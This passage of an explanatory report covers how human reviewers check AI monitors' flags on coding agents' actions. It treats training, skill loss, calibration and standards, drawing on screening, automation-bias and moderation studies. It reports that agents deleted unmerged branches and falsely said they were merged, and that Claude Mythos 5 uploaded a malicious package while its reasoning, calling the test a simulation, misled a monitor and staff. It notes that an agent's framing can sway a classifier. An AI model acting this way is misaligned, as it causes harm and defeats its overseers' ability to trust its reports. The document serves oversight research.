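Given these drawbacks, a company could reasonably require reviewers to record a provisional verdict before seeing the monitor's score, but only for the most serious flags and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers who change their verdict after seeing the score should have to cite something in the transcript that justifies the change, because those who can't have probably just deferred to the monitor.

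### The agent's own explanation

The transcript also contains the agent's account of what it was doing, in which the agent is in effect defending its actions. Anthropic's auto mode, which approves or blocks a coding agent's commands, withholds this account from its classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's other messages or the results of its commands. Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action.

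When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the results, the classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions. Anthropic added them together, so we can't tell which one made it worse. It suspects that the agent's framing was part of the cause, but also thinks that a shorter transcript is easier to read. Leaving out the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the results led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

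Withholding the results also has a drawback. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. A human reviewer would need the results for the same reason, since they show whether the agent checked that the branches were merged. The reasons for withholding the agent's commentary don't apply to the record of what happened.

In one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to judge that no real harm was occurring. With the reasoning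 removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless actions, so some of this increase could come from the monitor flagging more actions of every kind, rather than getting better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

In another of the incidents, an internal research model eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed the incident if that reasoning had been removed, because the harm was hard to recognise from the rest of the transcript.

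These results all concern machines, and people may not respond in the same proportions. But Anthropic's staff made a related mistake. In July they attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, largely because Claude had kept saying that it was in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, they concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased and said they should not have relied solely on what it claimed to believe. They had been working quickly, and the reasoning misled them only about the cause of the harm, which they had recognised all along. In the study of AI-written assertions described earlier, programmers also became more confident when they read an explanatory comment, even a bad one. In a 2026 case, however, a human reviewer refused an agent's harmful change despite manufactured support for it, according to the UK AI Security Institute, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent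 Masons.

Reviewers should therefore see the agent's explanation, but only after recording a provisional verdict on its actions. In the branch example, a reviewer who first read the agent's assurance that all 14 branches were merged might stop looking because of it, while one who had already searched the commands and found no check would recognise the assurance as a guess.

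## Training reviewers

Even with a well-designed display, a reviewer who doesn't know what a merged branch is won't think to check whether an agent deleted an unmerged one. Training can supply that knowledge, but nobody appears to have published a trial of training for reviewers of AI agents' actions. The closest evidence comes from airport screeners, who also look for rare threats among harmless items, and from laboratory studies of people running a simulated machine with an automated aid.

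A sensible programme would start with knowledge and worked cases, move on to practice with feedback, and include cases in which the monitor is wrong. Trainees would then judge real flags under supervision and return for refreshers after qualifying.

### Knowledge and worked cases

New reviewers need to know what the monitor receives, what the second filter tends to discard, and where to find facts missing from the transcript. They also need to know how agents go wrong, for example by treating a vague request as permission.

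Cases are a good way to teach this. With the 14 deleted branches, a trainer could stop at each command and ask the trainee what it establishes. At the command that lists the branches, for example, the trainer could ask whether the agent ever checked that they were merged. The trainer could then show a second version in which the agent did check, and the user did want the branches deleted from the server. The two transcripts look almost the same, but the reviewer should uphold the first flag and dismiss the second. A trainee who sees only the first version may just learn that deleting branches is bad.

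The evidence for worked cases is indirect. In the online code-review experiment, people noticed a flaw far more often when it was linked to a familiar attack, so the cases need to cover many kinds of failure.

### Practice with feedback

Airport screeners have practised on computers for decades. In one adaptive training system, the screener has 15 seconds to examine an X-ray image of a bag, click on any threat and decide whether the bag is safe. The software immediately shows whether the answer was right and highlights any threat. It begins with threats seen from an easy angle in tidy bags. As the screener improves, the software rotates the threats, hides them behind other objects and adds clutter. A 20-minute session covers 150 to 300 images.

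Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) found large increases in detection after training of this kind. A later study of 372 screeners at two European airports added a comparison group at each airport. About half of the screeners trained for 20 minutes a week on the adaptive system. The others used conventional software, which had fewer images and did not adjust to the individual.

Everyone took a test at the start, after three months and after six. It showed 128 bags twice each, once with a prohibited item and once without. The researchers measured d′ but kept the scores secret for security reasons. They did publish the size of each improvement in standard deviations, which here measure how much screeners differ from one another. After three months, the gains were:

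| | Items from the adaptive system's library | Similar items not in the library |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airport 1, adaptive training | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Airport 1, conventional training | 0.08 | about 0 |
| Airport 2, adaptive training | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Airport 2, conventional training | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Gains of around one standard deviation are large. At both airports, the average screener in the adaptive group was by then outperforming about 85% of the conventional group. Most of the improvement came in the first three months, although scores were still rising at six months.

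Screeners improved most on home-made bombs, which they had been worst at finding. After six months they found bombs slightly more easily than guns. Real bombs almost never turn up at checkpoints, so the screeners had probably lacked experience of what bombs look like. Reviewers of AI actions also lack experience of sabotage, so this result is encouraging. But every bomb in the test had wires, a detonator and a power source, and sabotage in a transcript may have no such recognisable parts.

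Conventional training did little or nothing, so practice does not always improve performance. The study doesn't show which feature of the adaptive system made the difference, because the two kinds of software differed in several ways. The test also used the same screen layout as the adaptive system, which may have given its users a small advantage. *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* (Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, 2007) also reports substantial gains, and argues that a good training library must be large and show threats from many angles.

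The gains on items outside the library are the most relevant to AI monitoring, since a reviewer will rarely see the same incident twice. But the researchers had matched each of those items with a similarly shaped one in the library. Other researchers found in 2005 that screeners did much worse when new images from the same categories replaced the ones they had trained on. A trainee who has studied ten force pushes may therefore recognise an eleventh, but we shouldn't expect them to recognise tampering with an experiment's results.

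Another screening study suggests that practice mainly teaches people what threats look like. Practice improved their scores much less on a test of coping with awkward angles, overlapping objects and clutter, a skill that seems to depend more on natural ability. If following a long, tangled transcript is a similar skill, a company would have to select for it when hiring.

Transcripts also take far longer to judge than bags. In six months of weekly sessions, a screener sees at least 3,900 images. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each transcript would get through about 100 in the same sessions. Short excerpts, such as a user's request followed by three or four commands, would allow much more practice, but trainees also need some full transcripts to learn to find the important passage themselves.

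Immediate feedback requires cases with known answers. Staged attacks and fully investigated past incidents are suitable, but ordinary dismissed flags are not, because some may have been dismissed by mistake. About half the practice cases should be harmful. Otherwise trainees will hardly ever see a real problem, and a long run of correct dismissals can make people stricter, as happened in the prevalence experiments.

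A trainee used to practice sets in which 50% of cases are harmful will still find far fewer in the live queue. Repeating short bursts of practice in which harmful cases are common, the method that raised detection in Wolfe's experiments, can ease this change. A reviewer might judge ten excerpts before each session, five of them harmful, and see the answer after each. The bursts mainly lower people's threshold for calling an action harmful, so they help reviewers who demand too much evidence but not those who can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. It is unclear whether the effect would last through a morning of real flags, nearly all of them false alarms.

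### Practice in which the monitor is wrong

If the monitor is right in every practice case, trainees will learn to agree with it. Psychologists in Berlin studied what happens when trainees see an automated aid fail.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check everything themselves by opening gauges and graphs. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid also missed two of the ten faults for half the students, while it worked perfectly for the rest.

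In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The latter group also checked the system more often, making about 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is too large to easily put down to chance.

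When the aid later missed another fault, the gap had almost disappeared (22% against 18%). The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. The practice is useful because people learn this before a failure that matters.

Experiencing misses did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who followed it had generally checked less, but about a fifth of them had opened every gauge they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

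An earlier experiment by the same group found the opposite pattern. Trainees who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more often when the aid was silent. The researchers concluded that, even for diagnoses, such training reduces complacency but may not eliminate it.

A company's practice cases should therefore cover each way its monitor can fail. Some should show a harmless action with a high score. Others should show a monitor that highlights a harmless command and misses the damaging one, or a summary that wrongly states that a user gave permission. Practice with misleadingly high scores may not protect reviewers against the other failures.

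Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. When the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail earlier (20.4%). Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no clear difference. Among students who worked the longer session, those who had seen the early failure checked slightly more of the relevant information throughout (97% against 92%).

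Far fewer students followed the wrong advice here than in the 2008 experiment, possibly because the researchers admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. If so, a company should make sure trainees can judge transcripts without a monitor before it gives them one.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the evidence against it, but four of those five seem not to have taken it in properly. A company that trains reviewers to open the right files should therefore also ask them what they found. For the deleted branches, the trainee would have to write down which command, if any, had checked whether the branches were merged.

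### Warnings and general courses

Warning reviewers that the monitor makes mistakes would take much less effort, but it may not be enough on its own. The students in Berlin all received that warning, and most of those who received nothing else overlooked the first miss. In Skitka's flight simulations, telling students that they must check the instructions did not reliably help either.

More specific information seems to work better. In an experiment on hiring software, people checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly after learning about its errors, but not after a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. A warning to reviewers might be more effective if it gave examples of the monitor's errors, such as "The monitor often mistakes a request to clean up branches for permission to delete them".

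The evidence that general courses on AI protect against automation bias is weak. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken one, and errors in a language model's advice still misled them. The trial shows that such a course isn't enough, but it included no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helps at all.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The Berlin results are compatible with this, since practice with failures reduced some errors but did not eliminate any. Training therefore can't replace withholding the monitor's score until the reviewer has made a first judgment.

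### Supervised work on real flags

Practice cases can't teach some things trainees need to know, such as which teams keep unusual branches, whom to ask about them, and how to uphold a flag without causing needless alarm. Trainees can learn these by judging real flags alongside an experienced reviewer. Both should record a verdict before they discuss the flag, because a trainee who hears the experienced reviewer's view first may simply adopt it.

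Live work is a poor way to learn to recognise threats. Under setting B in the earlier example, about one flagged action in 144 was harmful, so a trainee who judged 30 a day would see roughly one harmful action a week. The supervisor's verdict may also be wrong, and then the trainee learns the mistake. Practice cases should therefore continue during this stage.

The precedents for supervised work are mostly rules rather than experiments. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that US nuclear reactor operators who have not worked enough recent shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties. A company could apply the same idea to reviewers who return after months away, since the agents and the monitor may have changed in the meantime.

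### How reviewers lose their skills

Training can wear off even in people who review flags every day. A reviewer who used to write software may spend a year reading about what agents did and write hardly any code. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leave them with the rare emergencies that require the most skill.

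*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, saying that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, people have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge, so they become worse at judging what the agent did and rely on it more. Newcomers may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train new models on them, the models will become better at producing work that people approve without checking carefully.

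Much of this is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's own reports of losing concentration, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and studies of people who rely too much on AI. Most of that evidence concerns people who delegate their own tasks to AI. Dedicated reviewers practise judging all day and may well improve at it. The online workers in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, for instance, became more accurate at checking facts without help as they gained experience. But they were practising the skill that the study tested. A reviewer who reads hundreds of transcripts may get better at spotting an agent's unsupported claims while forgetting how the underlying software works.

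Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents take long sequences of actions, which are harder to judge than a page of search results, and they think capabilities are advancing too fast for people to catch up. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how quickly a reviewer's skill would decline.

The best direct evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills comes from medicine. An observational study found that after several clinics introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have made less effort without the AI or examined different kinds of patients, and the study can't separate these explanations.

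Similarly, studies of pilots have found that those who rely on cockpit automation lose more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires than of their ability to handle the controls. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total flying experience did. If reviewers are similar, having written code recently may matter more than ten years of past programming.

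### Why a better monitor can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why a company might let these skills decline even if it understands the risk. As a monitor improves, it catches more of the errors that skilled reviewers would have caught, so an extra hour of training prevents fewer errors. The training still costs the same, so a company that wants to keep its total costs down will buy less of it. Catching errors then depends more on the monitor, and the company notices the loss of skill only when the monitor fails.

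Their numerical example compares companies with monitors of different quality. The company with the best monitor catches 99.3% of errors, and the one with the worst catches 86.8%. But the first company has stopped all routine practice. If the monitors break down, the first company catches only 21.5% of errors, while the other still catches 75%. The first company starts retraining at once, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to six percentage points.

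These figures come from assumptions, not observations of any company. Another assumption in the model is that people add information while the monitor is working. If human skill mattered only when the monitor failed, a better monitor would not by itself make that skill less valuable. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing evidence isolates the mechanism they describe, and propose a long-term study that would test reviewers repeatedly and record how much they practise.

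Retraining takes time, and reviewers keep losing skill until it takes effect, so a promise to retrain them when something goes wrong does not cover the months in between. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and training takes effect in the fourth month after the monitor fails, the company must get through three months of decline. To stay above the minimum skill it needs, it has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times that minimum.

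Reviewers can also compensate temporarily by requiring less evidence before judging an action harmful. In the example, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises detection during the breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%. The reviewers are no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, since d′ is about 0.86 in both cases, and the company has to investigate four times as many false alarms.

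### Refreshers and hands-on work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and take refresher courses. For reviewers of coding agents, rotation could mean several weeks a year on an engineering team, which would refresh their knowledge of programming and the company's systems. But the reviewers would need to do some of the programming themselves, because engineers who only supervise coding agents also get out of practice.

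Reviewers should also judge some transcripts without the monitor's score or summary, so that they keep the skill they would need if the monitor failed. Practice cases should change as the agents do, since cases based on last year's failures may teach reviewers to recognise mistakes that newer models no longer make.

Other industries set minimum amounts of practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and they take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nobody knows the right minimum for reviewers of AI actions. Hours of practice are easier to measure than skill, but they can be misleading, as the conventional X-ray training showed. A company should therefore test its reviewers to decide whether its minimum is high enough.

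### What the EU requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and AI used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An AI company's internal coding agent would not usually fall into either group, so the rules are mostly a possible model for its reviewers rather than a legal obligation.

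Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes enabling them to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on its output. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

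Neither article applies yet, because amendments postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

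The amendments also weakened a broader duty in Article 4, which already applies to organisations that provide or use AI at work. These organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support staff in learning about it, but the text specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

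Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that requiring awareness will reduce automation bias much. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on people's motivation and working conditions, which the provider doesn't control. It would also be hard to prove in court that an overseer relied too much on a system, because often nobody knows what the right decision was.

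A more basic objection comes from the Berlin experiments, where the students who had only been warned presumably knew that the aid could fail, yet eight in ten overlooked its first miss. Article 26 is more promising because it requires competence and training, but Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how an organisation should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could require overseers to practise with a system that fails, instead of just warning them that it might.

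## Calibrating confidence and shared standards

Two reviewers who have passed the same training can still reach different verdicts on the same flag, and they can mean different things by "80% sure." These are separate problems, though people use "calibration" to mean fixing either one.

*Confidence calibration* is how closely reviewers' confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the flagged actions that a reviewer rates as 80% likely to be harmful should turn out to be harmful. Reviewers have a *shared standard* if they would uphold the same flags.

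Well-calibrated reviewers can still apply different standards. Suppose two reviewers see the same flagged force pushes, and both correctly give each one a 30% chance of being harmful. If one reviewer upholds every flag above 20% and the other every flag above 50%, they will disagree about all of them. Reviewers can also agree perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If two reviewers uphold the flag on every force push and always say they are 90% sure, but engineers had permitted half of those pushes, both are far too confident.

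A perfectly calibrated reviewer can also be useless. In the first worked example, 62 of the 504 flags that remained after the second filter were harmful. A reviewer who gave every flag a 12% chance of being harmful, without opening any transcripts, would be right on average but unable to tell the harmful flags from the harmless ones.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones in a single number. For each flag, take the reviewer's stated probability of harm, subtract the outcome (1 if the action was harmful, 0 if it wasn't) and square the result. The score is the average over all flags:

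Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Here are four verdicts from an imaginary reviewer:

| Flagged action | Stated probability of harm | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Deleted branches | 90% | Harmful | 0.01 |
| Force push | 70% | Harmless | 0.49 |
| Cancelled job | 20% | Harmless | 0.04 |
| Edited settings file | 5% | Harmless | 0.0025 |

The average is about 0.136. Lower is better, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. About 90% of this reviewer's total comes from the force push, because squaring penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. If the reviewer had said 40% for the force push, the score would have been 0.053.

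When harm is rare, Brier scores are hard to interpret. Suppose 10 flags in 1,000 are harmful. A reviewer who says 1% every time scores 0.0099, which looks very good. A second reviewer gives 20 flags a 30% chance of being harmful, and six of them are. This reviewer gives the other 980 a 0.4% chance, and four of those are harmful, for a score of 0.0082. The scores are close, although the second reviewer has found six of the ten harmful actions and the first has found none. A company should therefore report the percentage by which a reviewer improves on the score for repeating the base rate. The second reviewer's improvement is about 17%.

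### Using probabilities to route doubtful cases

Stated probabilities show which flags need a second look, which verdicts of "uphold" or "dismiss" alone do not. Suppose a reviewer rates 340 of the 504 flags at about 2%, 120 at about 20% and 44 at about 70%. If the reviewer is well calibrated, these groups contain about 7, 24 and 31 harmful actions. A colleague who spends ten minutes on each of the 120 flags rated at 20% will need 20 hours and will see about 24 harmful actions. The same 20 hours spent on flags rated at 2% would cover only two or three.

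Overconfidence undermines this. If reviewers give a group of flagged actions a 2% chance of being harmful, but 6% of them are, the company will dismiss about 20 harmful actions without a second look, instead of the expected seven.

People tend to be overconfident. On questions of moderate difficulty, those who say they are 90% sure are typically right only about 75% of the time, according to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*. Overconfidence is greatest when people are close to guessing, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In one two-choice task, people were right 47% of the time but their average confidence was 65%. The gap is smallest when accuracy is around 80%, and people who do better than that are often underconfident. Reviewers are therefore least likely to ask for help with the kinds of case they judge least accurately. The overconfident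 programmers who judged AI-written assertions fit this pattern.

In those two-choice tasks, however, a guess is right half the time. In a queue where 1% of flags are harmful, a reviewer who dismisses everything is right 99% of the time, so one who claims to be 95% sure is underconfident. Thousands of easy dismissals can hide serious overconfidence about the few flags the reviewer upholds, so a company should check calibration separately for upheld and dismissed flags.

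### Calibration training

Training can improve calibration quickly, though the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Participants improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

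Because the improvement came so early, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspect that people mostly learned to adjust their numbers in simple ways. Someone who finds out that their "90%" answers are right 75% of the time can start saying 75%. This doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so a reviewer's d′ would stay the same. A company that knew how often each reviewer's 90% verdicts were right could make the same adjustment with a lookup table and no training. Koriat and colleagues also allow that miscalibration may come from how people use the evidence, which changing the numbers afterwards would not fix.

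Later studies used shorter courses and measured the effect on accuracy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course on common errors of judgment in four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. People who took the course, which lasted less than an hour, had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't. An improvement of that size would lower the Brier score of the imaginary reviewer above from 0.136 to between 0.12 and 0.13. That makes the course worthwhile, but it would not be enough to make a poor reviewer good.

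*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a similar result with 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. Because the training was generic rather than about football, the result is more encouraging about transfer than the 1980 results, but the study was exploratory.

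### Why reviewers get too little feedback

Football forecasters find out who won every game, whereas reviewers of AI actions seldom learn whether a dismissal was right.

Suppose a company fully investigates five of a reviewer's dismissals every week, all of which the reviewer had rated 2% likely to be harmful. After a year it will have checked 260. It should find about five harmful actions if the reviewer is well calibrated and about ten if the true rate is 4%, but chance could easily produce seven in either case. A year of full investigations would therefore not reliably show whether the reviewer was underestimating the risk by half. This method is not feasible for the gravest kinds of sabotage, which may be far rarer than 2%.

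Feedback can also arrive too late for reviewers to learn much from it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its cybersecurity incidents, and a reviewer who got feedback that long afterwards on a flag they had dismissed would probably not remember why they dismissed it.

Practice cases with known answers give trainees feedback, but if half the cases are harmful, trainees will learn to give probabilities that are much too high for the live queue. Evidence that justifies an estimate of 80% in such a set is four times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence justifies only about 35% when 12% of flags are harmful, and about 4% when 1% are. Trainers should therefore tell trainees the base rate of each set and have them practise adjusting to a different one. The company can then hide test cases in the live queue to check whether reviewers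 make this adjustment at work.

### Measuring agreement

Even well-calibrated reviewers can apply different rules, so a company also needs two people to judge some of the same flags independently. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge the same 1,000 flags:

| | B upholds | B dismisses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A upholds | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A dismisses | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

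They agree on 980 flags, or 98%. This sounds impressive, but two people who each upheld 20 flags at random would agree about 96% of the time, simply because both would dismiss nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Both reviewers uphold 2% of flags and dismiss 98%, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If A and B had each upheld 20 flags with none in common, they would still have agreed on 96% of cases, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

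Kappa also depends on how many of the flagged actions are harmful. Two reviewers who each misjudge one flag in ten, whether harmful or harmless, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 82% of flags in any set. If half the flags are harmful, their kappa is 0.64, but if only 2% are, it is 0.12. A company that tested its reviewers on a balanced practice set and chose a target of 0.6 would wrongly conclude that their standards had collapsed when they moved to a live queue with few harmful actions.

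Day to day, the 20 flags that only one person upheld are more useful than any coefficient. When A and B discuss them, they should first find out why they differed. One may have known something the other didn't, such as a team's habit of keeping old versions of its product on unmerged branches. They may also have read the rule differently or wanted different amounts of evidence.

Stated probabilities help separate these explanations. If both reviewers gave a force push a 30% chance of being harmful, they agree about the evidence and only need to settle on a threshold. If one said 5% and the other 80%, a common threshold won't help, and they need to go back to the transcript or the rule.

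### How content moderators share a standard

Social media companies have far more experience of keeping reviewers' standards consistent, because thousands of moderators apply the same rules to posts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the company's methods. Moderators work from written policies and often specialise in particular policies and regions. Some have tools that highlight slurs and define difficult words. Moderators must record which policy a violating post breaks. Meta keeps training and testing them after their initial course and regularly audits random samples of their decisions.

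Recording the policy is useful because two reviewers can uphold the same flag for different reasons. For the deleted branches, one reviewer might object that the user never gave permission, and the other that the agent falsely described the branches as merged. They would then disagree if the next agent deleted branches without permission but reported it honestly.

To audit a decision, a company needs an answer to compare it with. It could ask several experienced reviewers to judge each test case separately, discuss their differences, and write down an agreed answer and the reason for it. If they still can't agree, the case should not count towards anyone's score, but it may show that the rule needs rewriting. The auditor should also record a verdict before seeing the original one, just as reviewers should judge a flag before seeing the monitor's score.

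Accuracy targets can do harm when violations are rare. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported that a contractor moderating Facebook posts in Phoenix had an accuracy target of 95%. If only 1% of flagged AI actions were harmful, a reviewer could beat that target by dismissing every flag. Separate targets for harmful and harmless cases would prevent this.

Retraining reviewers can also shift the standard they all apply. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of Instagram views that involved nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected how they labelled the samples. It gave a similar explanation for increases on Facebook and Instagram a quarter earlier, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

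After a company retrains its reviewers of AI actions, reported misbehaviour could likewise rise by half with no change in the agents. The company could check whether retraining caused a rise by asking the retrained reviewers to judge a sample of old flags again.

### How accurate moderation is

Moderators still make many mistakes under these systems. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. The newer figures don't show whether reviewers have become more accurate since 2018, because they include removals by software and leave out posts that Meta should have removed but didn't.

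The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle content, requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports to use a common EU template, for the second half of 2025. Some of the platforms' figures were:

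| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's software was apparently 100% accurate while missing nearly half of what it should have caught. Both can be true after rounding, because nearly all posts are harmless. YouTube's recall for users' content would mean that its software caught about one violation in 670. YouTube may have measured something different, since the platforms filled in the template inconsistently. For example, three of the eight gave figures by country when the template required them by language.

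A reported accuracy rate depends at least as much on how accuracy is defined as on performance. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but the table gives 91.8% for the second half. The drop more likely reflects a change in what TikTok counted than a sudden collapse in performance. A company that publishes an accuracy figure for its reviewers of AI actions should say which cases the figure covers and who decided the right answers.

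Averages can also hide poor performance on particular groups of cases. Meta later restored 4.1% of everything its software acted on across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, but for ordinary Facebook posts the figure ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. All the languages were above the overall average, probably because that average also includes more than 100 million closed accounts. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", so the differences between languages may partly reflect how often people complain. A company that monitors agents could likewise compare reviewers' accuracy on different programming languages or teams.

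### What appeals reveal

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans. People with a good case may be more likely to appeal, which would make 11% too high. Many people banned by mistake may have opened another account or given up instead of appealing, which would make 0.4% too low.

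A platform can reverse a large share of the decisions users appeal even when few of its decisions are wrong. TikTok reported 97.6% precision for automated removals, which implies that about one in 40 was wrong. In the same half-year, it reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided, according to Maynard's analysis of the EU reports, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Both figures can be correct because TikTok decided 15 million complaints but reported about 259 million actions under its own rules. The reversals, about seven million, were less than 3% of those actions.

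Reversal rates also vary widely between companies. Maynard's analysis puts them at 9.6% for YouTube and 93.5% for the online retailer SHEIN. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* that Apple reversed its decision in only eight of 370 appeals about closed accounts. A low rate may mean that the original decisions were good, or that the people who handle appeals rarely question them. A high rate may mean that the company decides hastily and relies on appeals to correct its mistakes.

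Appeals to outsiders provide a partial check on the companies' own answers. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes between users and several large platforms. The centre's staff judged whether each decision followed the platform's own policies, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases whose content they could examine. When platforms had left up posts that users reported as hate speech, the centre disagreed in 70% of cases. Users chose which decisions to dispute, so the platforms' ordinary decisions are surely better than these figures suggest. Still, the result shows that two groups of trained people often reach different verdicts on contested cases when applying the same written policy.

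Maynard also found that 85.5% of outside decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platforms, and suggests that either stronger cases reach this stage or platforms judge themselves too generously. But in 72% of the centre's decisions, the platform never supplied the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. If other bodies do the same, much of the 85.5% reflects missing evidence rather than bad moderation.

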